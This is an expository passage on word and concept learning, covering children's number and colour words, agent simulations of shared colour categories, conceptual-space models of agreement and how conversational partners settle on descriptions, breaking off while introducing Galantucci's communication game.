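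Children do better when the new word names an object. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom taught children and adults that one of several unfamiliar objects was a "koba", and many could still pick it out a month later. They were about as good at remembering which object had come from the experimenter's uncle, so this kind of memory is not limited to words.

Remembering a label well enough to say it is harder than recognising it. In *Why word learning is not fast*, Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012) note that children rarely retain a fast-mapped word for even five minutes. They tested this by teaching two- and three-year-olds names for unfamiliar toys and asking the children to say them, whereas Markson and Bloom's children only had to recognise "koba" when they heard it. Labels are therefore not always easy to learn, but one hearing can be enough to form a rough link between a label and a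 thing.

### Number words

*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (2026) gives the example of Emma, who is two and a half and has three crackers. She counts them correctly, but when her father asks for two, she hands him all three.

In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn tested children's understanding of number words by asking them to give her different numbers of objects. According to *On the relation between grammatical number and cardinal numbers in development*, children at first may give one object, or a handful, whatever number they hear. They then learn to give exactly one for "one" and more than one for any other number. They learn "two" roughly half a year later, "three" roughly half a year after that, and sometimes then "four". Finally, typically at age three or four, they grasp what psychologists call the *cardinal principle*, that they can produce any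 number they can count to by counting out objects and stopping at the right word.

Carey thinks that children reach this principle by treating the list of number words as placeholders. They notice that adding one object to a small set takes them to the next word in the list, and conclude that this is true for every number in the list. The psychologist David Barner has suggested instead that children may first learn counting as a routine that gets the right answer, and only gradually understand how it relates to adding one. If so, a child who correctly hands over six biscuits may not yet understand that six is one more than five.

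Infants can already tell two objects from three, so it is puzzling that children take so long to learn the word "three". In *Introducing Mr. Three*, Tillman, Wagner and Barner (2024) tested whether children fail to notice the number or fail to realise that the word stands for it. They told 144 children who did not yet know "three" a story about a giraffe with three spots. The experimenter introduced him to some children by the name "Mr. Three" and to others as "the giraffe with three spots". The children then had to find him among giraffes with one, three, four and eight spots. In a similar experiment, 56 children who did not know "purple" had to find a giraffe with purple spots. The table shows how often the children chose correctly. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

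| Children | Learned a name | Learned a description |
|---|---|---|
| Knew only "one" | 45% | 33% |
| Knew "one" and "two" | 69% | 53% |
| Did not know "purple" | 48% | 43% |

Children found Mr. Three more often than the giraffe with three spots, although the pictures were the same. The difference for purple was too small to be reliable. When children looking for "three spots" chose wrongly, they picked the giraffe with eight just over half the time, so some children may have thought "three" meant "a lot". Tillman and colleagues conclude that part of the difficulty is choosing an exact number from several possible meanings.

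The children could have recognised Mr. Three by the pattern of his spots, as people recognise a face, without yet having the concept of exactly three. When they had to find his grandmother, whose three spots formed a different pattern, the name no longer gave them a reliable advantage. However, the researchers point out that children may not expect a giraffe to have the same number of spots as his grandmother. After the training, only 8 of 129 children could reliably hand over three toys.

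Bilingual children provide better evidence, because they presumably need only one concept of two but have to learn two words for it. Wagner, Kimura and colleagues (2015), in *Why is Number Word Learning Hard?*, tested children in both of their languages. About two thirds of those who had not yet grasped the cardinal principle were at different stages in the two languages. A child might give two objects correctly in Spanish but not in English, even though she could count well past two in both. She had the concept and knew the English word, but had not yet connected them. But children who had grasped the cardinal principle in one language had generally grasped it in the other too. This suggests that much of learning "two" is connecting the word with a number, whereas the cardinal principle is a new idea that a child can use in any language once she has it.

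The connections are still uneven after children grasp the principle. In *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children*, Marchand, Schoener and colleagues (2026) tested 66 children who had grasped it in both languages. They showed the children up to eight dots for one second, too briefly for them to count easily. For one to four dots, the children gave the right number 91% of the time in the language in which they could count higher and 88% in the other, a small but reliable difference.

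Grammar also affects the delay. English speakers say "dog" for one and "dogs" for more, which gives children a clue to the meaning of "one". Mandarin mostly lacks this distinction, and *Numerical morphology supports early number word learning* (Le Corre, 2016) found that children learning Mandarin understood the word for "one" three to six months later than children learning English. It seems very unlikely that the Mandarin learners were slower to form the concept of a single thing.

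### Colour words

Colour words can be difficult for a child who knows none. Carey and Bartlett describe a 1978 dissertation by Mabel Rice, who taught colour words to 11 such children aged about three. They needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects and 52 to learn "green" for green ones. Rice then taught them to use each word for the right colour. Four could not do this after 1,000 trials, and the others needed 430 on average.

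Many psychologists concluded that children struggle to realise that colour words are about colour at all. According to *The Enigma of Number*, sighted children at first use these words much as blind children do. They say "yellow banana", but they cannot pick out an unfamiliar object by its colour. A child never encounters a colour or a number in isolation, and almost any scene contains several of each.

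In *Color word learning is a gradual inductive process*, Wagner, Dobkins and Barner (2012) found that children partly understand colour words before they use them as adults do. They asked 98 children, most of them between two and five, to name 11 colours twice, once on toy fish and once in a book. The children often used a word too broadly, but they also applied it to the right colour for 76% of the words they misused. A child who called orange things red, for example, would usually call red things red too. In 52% of their mistakes, children confused neighbouring colours, compared with 27% expected by chance. Both patterns appeared even among the eight children who did not yet use any colour word as adults do.

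A child might call an orange fish "red" only because she has no better word for it. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which children handed over the fish that the experimenter asked for, instead of naming colours themselves. Of their mistakes, 58% still involved neighbouring colours, compared with 30% expected by chance, so their categories do seem to have been too broad. *Slow mapping* (2013), by the same researchers, attributes most of the delay to learning where the boundaries between colours lie.

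Languages draw the boundaries between colours in different places, so a child cannot learn them by eyesight alone. English, Russian and Korean, for example, divide blues and greens differently. A child's concept of blue may be good enough for talking about the sky long before it matches her parents' concept. In this respect, colour words support the claim that concepts are slower to acquire than labels.

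The feedback children get may also affect how quickly they acquire concepts. Vogt and Smith's *Learning colour words is slow* compared two kinds of simulated agents. Some found out after each exchange whether they had understood a word correctly, while others could only compare the situations in which they heard it. The agents that got feedback learned much faster and ended up with more similar categories. Most researchers think adults rarely correct children's use of words, so children may learn more like the slower agents.

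### Guessing words from silent films

The strongest evidence that a delay need not be caused by a missing concept comes from adults. In 1999 Jane Gillette, Lila Gleitman and their colleagues showed university students silent videos of mothers playing with their toddlers. A beep sounded whenever the mother had said a particular word, and the students had to guess the word. The words were the nouns and verbs the mothers used most often, and the students saw six clips for each. They identified about 45% of the nouns but only about 15% of the verbs.

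The participants had known all these words for years, so they did not lack any of the concepts. They did better with verbs for visible actions, such as "push", than with verbs such as "think". When a mother says "think", she may be doing nothing in particular, or her child may be throwing a ball.

When the students also had the mothers' sentences, with only the verb replaced by a nonsense word, they identified about 90% of the verbs, compared with fewer than 10% of the same verbs from the scenes alone. The sentences helped them work out which of their existing concepts the mother had in mind, but gave them no new concepts.

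This may also help explain which words children learn first. Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) note that early vocabularies are concrete and tend to name kinds of things. Snedeker and Gleitman (2004) argued that other words come later largely because children must first be able to use sentences in this way. Snedeker and other colleagues later studied preschoolers whom American families had adopted from China. These children were older than most beginners and already knew a good deal of Chinese, but their first English words were also mostly nouns. They went through the same stages as infants, but faster.

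Tests on adults show that toddlers could be slow to learn "think" even if they already had the concept of thinking, though the tests cannot show that toddlers do have it. Learning a word late is therefore poor evidence that a child acquired the concept late, unless other evidence supports that conclusion, such as the way the cardinal principle carries over from one language to another.

### Invented words for pictures

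These causes are difficult to separate in children, but easier to separate in a computer program, where a researcher can make every label equally easy to learn and vary only the categories. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, did this with words from Lewis Carroll such as "slithy" and "vorpal", which the programs treated as arbitrary tags. A neural network already trained on a large collection of images turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar pictures. Each program saw five pictures for each word and then had to name new pictures. The simplest program averaged the five embeddings for each word and gave each new picture the word whose average was closest to the picture's embedding.

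With three words to choose from, guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The simplest program was right 94% of the time when each word stood for one category, such as frogs. When each word covered two categories, accuracy was 85% if their embeddings were close together, 65% if they were further apart and 53% if they were very far apart. This last result is well above 33%, so the program had learned something even about the strangest categories, although Vera describes the result as approaching chance.

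Averaging is a poor way to learn a scattered category. If "slithy" means frogs and ships, the average of its examples may lie between them, where there are few pictures of either. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a program that stored every example separately also scored 53%. Another possible reason is that words that join unlike things are more likely to give similar things different names. Confusing a ship with a truck leads to a mistake only if they have different names.

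Vera then tested whether accuracy depended on how alike the two categories looked or how closely they were related in meaning. The experiment used 100 pairs of categories, each pair under one word, and measured relatedness with WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The programs were right about 88% of the time for pairs that looked alike and 82% for pairs that did not, and in both cases it made almost no difference whether the categories were related in meaning. Visual distance explained 24.5% of the variation in accuracy that semantic distance left unexplained (the partial R²), while semantic distance explained only 0.2% of what visual distance left unexplained.

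It is not very surprising that meaning mattered so little, because the programs could learn only from the embeddings. A child can also be told that whales feed their young on milk, and learn from this that a whale belongs with cows rather than sharks. The network that produced the embeddings was fixed, so the programs could not learn to use a feature missing from the embeddings, or to represent two things as more similar because they shared a name. Children may have to do something like this to learn "three" or "blue".

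Vera also tested whether sharing words would change how a group of programs represented its categories. Programs that had learned from different examples gave the same name to 93% of test pictures without any contact, and to 98% when they received feedback on the group's choices. But the averages they stored for each word hardly moved closer together. They agreed mainly because they all used the same network to interpret the pictures.

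### How labels help people form categories

People can change which features they pay attention to, and a label sometimes helps them do it. *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, by Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, contrasts the view that words label concepts people already have with the view that words help create them. The psychologist Gary Lupyan tested the second view in 2007 with David Rakison and James McClelland. Adults had to learn which of two kinds of imaginary alien to approach and which to avoid, and found out after each choice whether they were right. Some also learned a made-up name for each kind, which gave no further information about which aliens to approach.

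The people who learned the names learned the categories faster. Telling people where each kind of alien lived did not help in the same way, so the benefit did not come simply from having an extra fact about each category. The names seem to have made it easier to pay attention to what aliens of the same kind had in common.

Labels may have a similar effect before children can talk. In experiments by Sandra Waxman and her colleagues, infants saw pictures from one category, such as dinosaurs, while hearing either a phrase with a made-up noun or a series of tones. They then saw a new dinosaur next to something else, such as a fish. Even at three or four months, infants who had heard the noun, but not those who had heard tones, looked longer at one of the new pictures than at the other, a sign that they had grouped the dinosaurs together.

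The psychologists Christopher Robinson and Vladimir Sloutsky argue that such results may show only that unfamiliar sounds distract infants and that speech distracts them less. In some of their experiments, infants formed categories at least as well in silence as with speech. This is a serious objection to the infant studies, but it does not apply to Lupyan's adults, who learned faster with names than without them.

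The learners in all these experiments also saw examples, and a shared label may have encouraged them to compare those examples. If Ann had called both the red ball and the red cube a "bim", Ben would have had a reason to look for something they had in common.

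## How agents bring their categories into line

In the naming game and the game with jars, the players know the cases from the start and only have to find words for them. Luc Steels, who devised the naming game, and his colleague Tony Belpaeme later asked whether a group could work out its words and categories at the same time. This looks circular, because a group can hardly name a category that its members do not yet share, and they may never come to share it unless they can talk about it.

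In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) tested the idea with simulated agents that had to sort and name colours. The work had a practical aim, since robots on a distant planet, for example, would need words for things that nobody had foreseen when programming them.

### Telling colours apart

A typical population had ten agents. They saw 1,269 coloured chips of the kind that anthropologists use to study colour words. An agent registered each chip as three numbers, for its lightness, its place between green and red, and its place between blue and yellow.

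Each of an agent's categories was a small network of units. Each unit responded most strongly to one colour, and more weakly to colours further from it. The agent put a colour chip in whichever category responded to it most strongly.

The agents began without any categories and built them up by playing what Steels calls the *discrimination game*:

1. The agent sees four chips, one of which is the target.
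2. It puts each chip in the category that fits best.
3. If the target is the only chip in its category, the agent succeeds and strengthens that category.
4. If another chip is in the same category, the agent fails. An agent that succeeds in fewer than 95% of its games then creates a new category around the target's colour. A more successful agent stretches an existing category by adding a unit for that colour.

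An agent with only one category puts every colour chip in it. When it has to tell a red chip from three others, it fails and creates a second category for colours near that red. All its categories also weaken slightly after every game, so it gradually forgets the ones it doesn't use.

Within 1,000 games, the agents succeeded almost every time, compared with about 26% of the time for agents with random categories. But they had divided up the colours differently, because four chips can be told apart using many divisions.

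### Adding words

Steels and Belpaeme then had the agents play a *guessing game* in pairs. Both agents see the same four chips, but only the speaker knows which is the target. A round goes like this:

1. The speaker looks for a category that contains the target and none of the other chips.
2. It says the word it connects most strongly with that category, or invents one if it has none.
3. If the hearer knows the word, it points to the chip that best fits the category it connects with that word.
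4. If this is the target, both agents strengthen the link between the word and their category, weaken competing links, and strengthen the category itself.
5. If it is the wrong chip, both weaken the link. The speaker points to the target, and the hearer adjusts its category to fit.
6. If the hearer does not know the word, the speaker points to the target. The hearer connects the word with a category that picks out the target, and creates one if necessary.

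Suppose Ann and Ben both sort chips by colour, but Ann's blue includes turquoise and not violet, while Ben's includes violet and not turquoise. Ann wants Ben to pick a turquoise chip, so she says her word for blue, and he points to a violet one. She then points to the turquoise chip, and he widens his category to include it. When Ben is the speaker, Ann adjusts her categories in the same way.

In the guessing game, feedback on names also changes the agents' categories, whereas it hardly changed how Vera's programs represented their pictures. Agents keep the categories that help them make themselves understood, and they form new ones around colours that someone has already named.

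Steels had earlier used guessing games in the Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999. Its agents looked through movable cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard, so they could describe an object by its position or size as well as its colour. Because agents can choose among several kinds of feature, they can use a word successfully for a long time while meaning different things by it. Steels and Belpaeme give the example of a word that means "bright" to some agents and "yellow" to others. The difference shows up only when they talk about something like a bright blue object.

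### Evolution, learning alone and learning with words

The researchers compared these two kinds of learning with evolution. In the evolving populations, agents had fixed categories from birth. After 50 discrimination games, the more successful half survived, and each survivor produced one copy of itself with a random change, such as an extra category.

The researchers measured how much two agents differed by comparing each agent's categories with the other's closest ones. Identical sets of categories give a score of zero. The table shows the range of average scores for five populations of each kind, first between agents of the same population and then between agents of different populations.

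| How the agents got their categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Evolution | 0.05 to 0.4 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Learning with the guessing game | 0.3 to 0.55 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

Evolution made the agents of a population nearly identical, because the descendants of a few successful agents took over. The guessing game had almost the same effect without inheritance, and the agents came to understand each other in about 90% of games. Many of the remaining failures probably involved colours near a category boundary, because two agents could easily put such a colour in different categories.

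Learning was also much faster than evolution. When the researchers added new colours, learners adapted within about two dozen games, while evolving populations needed about 20 generations. New agents could learn the established words and categories, as long as they did not replace the older agents too quickly.

The scores depend partly on how many categories the agents have, so comparing the two columns is safer than comparing the three rows. All the agents had the same perception and saw the same set of chips. Two populations that learned with words still differed from each other about ten times as much as members of the same population did, so neither the chips nor the agents' perception had determined where the category boundaries should go.

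Steels and Belpaeme inferred from the scores that agents who had learned their categories alone would differ too much to communicate. A more direct test would have been to let those agents learn words without changing their categories, and see how often they understood each other.

The chips covered the range of colours fairly evenly, but some colours are much more common than others in the real world. Agents that saw colours in their real-world proportions might form the same categories without talking. The researchers tested this with 25,000 pixels from photographs of plants, animals and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of towns. Using a standard method for sorting data into groups, they found that the categories varied only about half as much between agents as they did with random colours.

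This effect is considerable, but the agents still did not end up with the same categories. The photographs also brought their categories only slightly closer to human colour categories, with a correlation of 0.62 for natural scenes and 0.58 for towns, compared with 0.56 for random colours.

### What the simulations leave out

In one of the many commentaries published with the article, the neuroscientist Thomas Wachtler called the main result almost trivial, because any connection between the agents would make their categories more alike if nothing pulled them apart. His point is reasonable, but it was not obvious how weak the connection could be and still have this effect. The agents never had access to each other's categories. They only heard words, saw where others pointed and found out whether a guess was right.

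Another objection was that the agents were too similar to begin with. Jameson pointed out in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that they all had the colour vision of a standard human observer. People's colour vision varies, and colour-blind people still share colour words with everyone else.

Steels and Belpaeme reported an experiment in which their student Joris Bleys randomly varied how each agent perceived colours. These agents learned to communicate as successfully as agents with identical perception, although their categories differed about twice as much (6.45 compared with 3.18).

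The agents may not have sorted the chips differently. If one agent registers every colour as slightly redder than another does, its categories will have different positions in its own set of numbers, and the measure would count this as a difference even if both agents' categories contained exactly the same chips.

Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objected to the task because an agent that tells a target from three other chips is only comparing things it can see at the same time. To categorise something, the agent must recognise what kind of thing it is when it appears alone. Mushroom gatherers have to do this, and they learn from the consequences of their mistakes. Harnad also thought colours were unusual, because people can describe a chair to someone who does not know the word, but can hardly describe a colour.

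Steels and Belpaeme replied that the right category always depends on the task. If all the mushrooms in a wood are yellow, there is no point in telling someone to avoid the yellow ones. They accepted that much of Harnad's criticism would have applied if they had been trying to explain how language evolved.

Harnad still seems right about the mushrooms, because a poisonous one is poisonous whatever grows next to it. In the simulations, no way of dividing up the colours is correct in this sense, so the agents only have to match each other. The simulations are therefore a good model of how people might agree where blue ends, but not of how they learn which mushrooms to eat.

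Vogt and Smith, whose own agents learned more slowly without feedback, objected that adults rarely correct children's use of words. Steels and Belpaeme answered that nobody corrects a word in the guessing game either, and that the agents only find out whether the other one understood. A mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll will not just ignore it. They added that learning without feedback would be too slow for people who need to adjust to each other within a single conversation. That is plausible for adults, but it does not show that children learn their first colour words from feedback.

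Michael Webster and Paul Kay compared the simulations with data from real speakers. The simulated agents agreed closely within a population and much less between populations. The World Color Survey covered 110 unwritten languages, with about 24 speakers of each. In that survey, by contrast, speakers of the same language often disagreed about the best example of a colour, while the average choices for different languages were quite similar. In other studies, a light that one person picked as pure green could be pure yellow or pure blue to someone else.

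Averages vary less than individuals do, and Webster and Kay also found that the languages differed by more than chance would explain. Still, so much disagreement within a language is hard to reconcile with the near-identical categories in the simulations. Steels and Belpaeme also found this puzzling. They suggested that the simulations might apply to small groups who talk to each other often, such as a family or a team of architects, and not to a whole language, but they admitted that there was almost no evidence about such groups.

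The simulations also can't produce the mistake Ben made about "bim", because their agents perceive only colour. Another commentator imagined one population with six words for colours meeting another with six words for brightness and ripeness, and expected that they would soon communicate quite well, although neither would have the other's concepts.

### Concepts as regions of a space

The three numbers that these agents use for colours form a simple *conceptual space*, a geometric model in which similar things lie close together and a concept is a region. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who developed this approach, argues that these regions are usually *convex*, meaning that everything between any two points in a region also belongs to it. If two shades are both blue, every shade between them is also blue. A word that meant "frog or ship" would cover two separate regions, which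 together are not convex.

Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, use conceptual spaces to explain how people with different concepts can still reach an understanding. Suppose that what Ann and Ben each have in mind is a point in their own space. When Ann speaks, Ben's point moves, and when he answers, hers may move too. A round of conversation therefore turns one pair of points into another. Warglien and Gärdenfors say that minds meet when the conversation reaches a pair that another round would not change, which mathematicians call a *fixed point*.

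Their simplest example is joint attention. A child points at something, and once the child and the adult each see that the other is looking at it, neither has any reason to adjust.

They then apply a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer published around 1910. Let C be a convex space that is limited in size and includes its own edges. Let f be a continuous rule that takes every point of C to a point of C, where continuous means that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the result. Then f(x) = x for at least one point x in C. Here C contains every possible pair of one point from Ann's space and one from Ben's, and f describes what one round of conversation does to each pair. The two spaces can be different.

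### What Brouwer's theorem does not show

The theorem is easy to prove for the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose 0 is a pure green, 1 is a pure blue, and Ann puts the boundary between them at x. After Ben has reacted and she has adjusted, she puts it at f(x). She can't move the boundary below 0 or above 1, so f(x) − x is positive or zero when x = 0, and negative or zero when x = 1. Because f is continuous, f(x) − x must equal zero somewhere in the interval, and at that point f(x) = x.

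Whether Ann ever reaches such a point depends on the rule she uses to adjust. The table shows the results of two rules when she starts at 0.8.

| Round | f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x | f(x) = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6125 | 0.8 |

Under the first rule, each round halves the distance between her boundary and 0.6, the only fixed point. The rule f(x) = 1 − x has a fixed point at 0.5, but her boundary alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever. This could happen if Ben started at 0.2 and they both kept adopting each other's boundary at the same time.

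There can also be many fixed points. If Ann and Ben each repeatedly move their boundary a quarter of the way towards the other's, both boundaries will approach the midpoint between their starting positions. Any boundary they already share is a fixed point, and the one they approach depends on where they began.

Another theorem, by Stefan Banach, gives a condition under which people are sure to approach a single fixed point. Each round must bring any two possible starting positions closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The rule f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x meets this condition because it halves the distance between them, but f(x) = 1 − x leaves the distance unchanged. Warglien and Gärdenfors suggest that ordinary conversation tends to have this narrowing effect because people try to be truthful and informative. That seems likely when a conversation goes well, but whether it happens in a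 particular case depends on the speakers and can't be determined from the geometry alone.

Two people can reach a fixed point without agreeing. If Ann keeps her boundary at 0.8 and Ben keeps his at 0.2, nothing changes, so this is a fixed point too. They were at a fixed point when the lesson about "bim" ended, since both thought it had gone well. Warglien and Gärdenfors accept that people can stop adjusting while still meaning different things, and compare this to two parties who interpret the same contract differently. They mention a 1960 American court case in which the two sides had agreed on a sale of chicken, but the buyer expected young birds for frying and the seller delivered older ones fit only for stewing.

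It is also doubtful whether people's reactions are continuous, because a small difference in colour can make a speaker switch words, and the listener may then react very differently. If Ann moves to 0.8 whenever she is below 0.5, and to 0.2 otherwise, her rule has no fixed point.

Warglien and Gärdenfors reply that a limited vocabulary can still approximate a continuous rule. Words can stand for typical examples, and people can work out what to do with the cases in between. A standard theorem shows that, given enough examples, this method can come as close as one likes to any continuous rule. But the theorem shows only that words could work this way, and people may not react so smoothly.

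### Why categories tend to be convex

Brouwer's theorem requires the whole space to be convex, but not each concept in it, so it does not explain why a word like "blue" should cover a convex region. A signalling game that Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij described in 2007 explains this better. The sender sees a colour and says one of a fixed number of words. The receiver then chooses a colour, and both players do better the closer it is to the one the sender saw.

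Suppose the colours run from 0 to 1 and are all equally likely, and Ann has only the words "bim" and "dax". If Ben chooses 0.2 when he hears "bim" and 0.6 when he hears "dax", Ann should say "bim" for everything below 0.4, because those colours are closer to 0.2. Ben can then do better by choosing the middle of each of her ranges, 0.2 and 0.7. Ann should now move her boundary to 0.45, halfway between his new choices. If they continue like this, the boundary moves to 0.475 and on towards 0.5, while Ben's choices approach 0.25 and 0.75.

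Ann's categories are convex at every step because she always uses the word whose typical colour is closest to the one she sees. The same is true with more words and dimensions, because assigning each point in a space to the nearest of several typical examples always produces convex regions. In another 2007 paper, Jäger showed that, under fairly general assumptions, populations can also evolve convex categories without anyone working out the best reply.

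This result applies only where being close to the intended meaning is useful. A nurse might find it useful to have one word for body temperatures that are dangerously high or low. That category is not convex, because safe temperatures lie between its two parts.

The game can also have several solutions. Suppose colour varies from left to right across a square, and shape varies from bottom to top. With two words, Ann and Ben could divide the square into left and right halves or into upper and lower halves. Both divisions are convex and would score equally well, so one pair of players might sort by colour and another by shape.

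The geometric account suggests how people who sort differently might come to agree. Warglien and Gärdenfors point out that distances in a conceptual space depend on how much weight a person gives each dimension. If Ben started paying more attention to colour, the red ball would become closer to the red cube than to the blue ball, and he would begin to sort as Ann does. He could do this only if his space already had a dimension for colour.

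### When people want different meanings

In all the games so far, the players are equally happy with any code or category that they share. In real life, people often want to agree on a meaning but have different preferences about what it should be. For example, forest owners, environmentalists and officials all need a definition of "natural forest", but the definition they choose may affect what the owners are allowed to cut down.

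Warglien and Gärdenfors, in *Meaning Negotiation*, treat bringing categories into line as a bargaining problem. Suppose Mary and Joe are discussing what counts as a strong beer, in a space with one dimension for bitterness and another for alcohol. Each has an ideal example and is less happy with other examples the further they are from it. Beyond a certain distance, each would rather disagree than accept the example. The examples each person accepts therefore form a circle around that person's ideal.

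If the circles overlap, the agents can agree on a point in the overlap. They should choose one on the straight line between their ideals, because from any point off the line they could move to one on it that at least one of them likes more and neither likes less. To predict which point the agents will choose, Warglien and Gärdenfors use a method that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930.

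Here is how it might work. Put Mary's ideal at 0 and Joe's at 1, and suppose that an agreement is worth 0.8 to each of them, minus its distance from their ideal. Disagreement is worth nothing, so they can agree anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Mary proposes 0.3 and Joe proposes 0.6:

- Mary would get 0.5 from her own proposal and 0.2 from Joe's. It is worth her while to insist only if the risk that the talks break down is less than 60%.
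- Joe would get 0.4 from his own proposal and 0.1 from Mary's, so he can accept a risk of up to 75%.

Mary can tolerate less risk, so she makes the next concession. They then repeat the comparison from their new positions until they agree. They end at the point where the product of their gains is largest, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Here it is 0.5, halfway between their ideals. If an agreement were worth 1 to Joe instead of 0.8, he would have more to lose from a disagreement, and the result would be 0.4, closer to what Mary wants.

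People probably do not calculate like this when they talk about beer, but there is some evidence that stubbornness helps. In a 2007 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien, pairs of players had to develop a code for a set of geometric figures. Those who showed early on that they would not give way had a decisive advantage in getting the other player to adopt their code.

Social status may have a similar effect. In a commentary on the colour simulations, the psychologist James Hampton suggested that low-status agents should adapt quickly and high-status ones slowly, much as children adapt to adults. Steels and Belpaeme replied that other researchers had already tried this with the naming game and found that it made the language more conservative.

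If Mary's and Joe's circles don't overlap, neither can concede enough to satisfy the other. Warglien and Gärdenfors suggest that people may then try to change the space, for instance by giving one dimension more weight or leaving another out. Two people who can't agree on how bitter a strong beer has to be may still be willing to judge strength by alcohol alone.

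## How partners agree on a description in conversation

When two people need to talk about a particular thing, one of them usually tries a description and changes it if the other seems puzzled. They seldom bargain over a definition as Mary and Joe did. Psychologists study how people settle on a description by having pairs talk about things that have no usual name. They often use *tangrams*, which are figures made from seven simple shapes. The same figure can look like a dancer to one person and a bird to another.

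### Putting twelve figures in order

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, asked eight pairs of students to arrange 12 tangrams. One student, the director, had the figures in a certain order. The other, the matcher, sat behind a screen and had to put her own copies in the same order. Each pair could talk freely and did the task six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

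In one exchange, the director said that the next figure looked like a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director laughed and agreed, and the matcher said "Okay". On the next trial, the director called the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

The matcher came up with the final description, although it was the director's job to describe the figures. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a director's description is only a proposal. The matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting him go on to the next figure. If she is not satisfied, she can ask for more detail, add some herself or propose a different description, which the director can accept or reject. They continue until both believe she has understood well enough for their purpose. This is much like the cycle of guessing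 and checking that Rapaport calls negotiation.

On the first trial, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns for each figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about 1 turn. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". A pair in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) went from 54 words and 6 turns to 4 words and 2 turns.

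On the first trial, the directors said just enough to distinguish each figure from those still on the table, and their descriptions became about 4.6 words shorter with each figure they placed. By the sixth trial, the decline was only 0.4 words per figure, although the number of figures left fell just as before. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs had come to rely on descriptions they had already accepted. An 8-word description has few words to lose, but the decline also shrank as a share of the average length, from about 11% per figure to 5%.

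### Pacts between partners

A matcher who accepts "the ice skater" also agrees to see the figure as a skater. Other students saw the same figure as a ballerina, or as a person with one leg sticking out behind. In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between particular partners to describe a thing in a certain way.

Their experiments used pictures of ordinary objects. When a set contained several shoes, a pair might call one of them "the pennyloafer". When that shoe was later the only one in the set, directors often kept saying "pennyloafer", even though "the shoe" would have been enough. This alone is weak evidence of a pact, because people often say more than they need to. Stronger evidence is that directors were more likely to go back to "shoe" with a new partner.

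Pacts can also affect how people describe things they have not discussed. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), the members of 163 pairs separately described 20 tangrams, then played a game together using ten other tangrams. The pacts they formed in the game carried over to tangrams they had never discussed. The partners had therefore come to share more than names for particular tangrams, perhaps a habit of seeing the figures as people.

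### Agreeing how to picture a maze

A tangram director can name a whole figure, but two people discussing a position in a maze first need some way of dividing the maze up. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, studied this with a computer game. Two players in different rooms moved through mazes of small boxes joined by paths. Gates blocked some paths, and a player could often open them only by getting the other player to move to a particular box. Neither could see where the other was, so they had to keep describing positions.

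The researchers collected 1,396 descriptions from 56 games and found that the players pictured the maze in four main ways.

| How the player pictured the maze | Example of a description | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| As a network of paths | From the bottom right, go two along and two up | 36.8% |
| As a grid | C 4 | 23.4% |
| As a set of lines | Third line from the bottom, third box from the right | 22.5% |
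| As a collection of shapes | Top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

A player has to know how the other pictures the maze to understand even a simple word like "row", which some pairs used only for horizontal lines of boxes and others only for vertical ones. Each way of picturing the maze also makes some positions hard to describe. Two players who thought of it as a network of paths had great trouble describing a box close to a corner, because the only route from the corner to the box was long and winding. Someone who pictured a grid could have given its position immediately.

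Of the 20 pairs who played two games, 10 had partners who mainly described positions in the same way in the first game, and 19 did in the second. Fewer than a third of pairs would have matched by chance.

The players rarely reached this agreement by discussing it. They negotiated a scheme in only 15 games, usually after many descriptions had caused trouble, and only 59% of their later descriptions in those games followed it. Garrod and Anderson think most players followed a simpler rule: they described a position in the same way they had just had to interpret their partner's last description. If both players do this, they will soon be using the same scheme.

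Nobody can improve a scheme without breaking the rule. Some pairs avoided this problem by letting one player lead. In one game, a player described positions by horizontal lines until his partner started using vertical ones, and then he did the same. When the partner later switched to pairs of numbers, such as "three, three", the player followed again, and both used number pairs for their remaining 54 descriptions.

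The rule can also leave a misunderstanding in place. Suppose two players call the middle box of a five-by-five grid "C 3", but one is counting from the top left and the other from the bottom right. The middle box has the same name either way. They will discover the difference when one says "A 1" and the other looks in the opposite corner. Ann and Ben had the same problem when they both called the red ball a bim.

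### Starting without any signs

The maze players could speak English to each other. *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005) examined what people do without a common language. Ten pairs played a video game with four rooms, each marked by a different icon. The two players started each round in different rooms and had to end up in the same one, each moving at most once. They could see each other's location only when they were in the same room.

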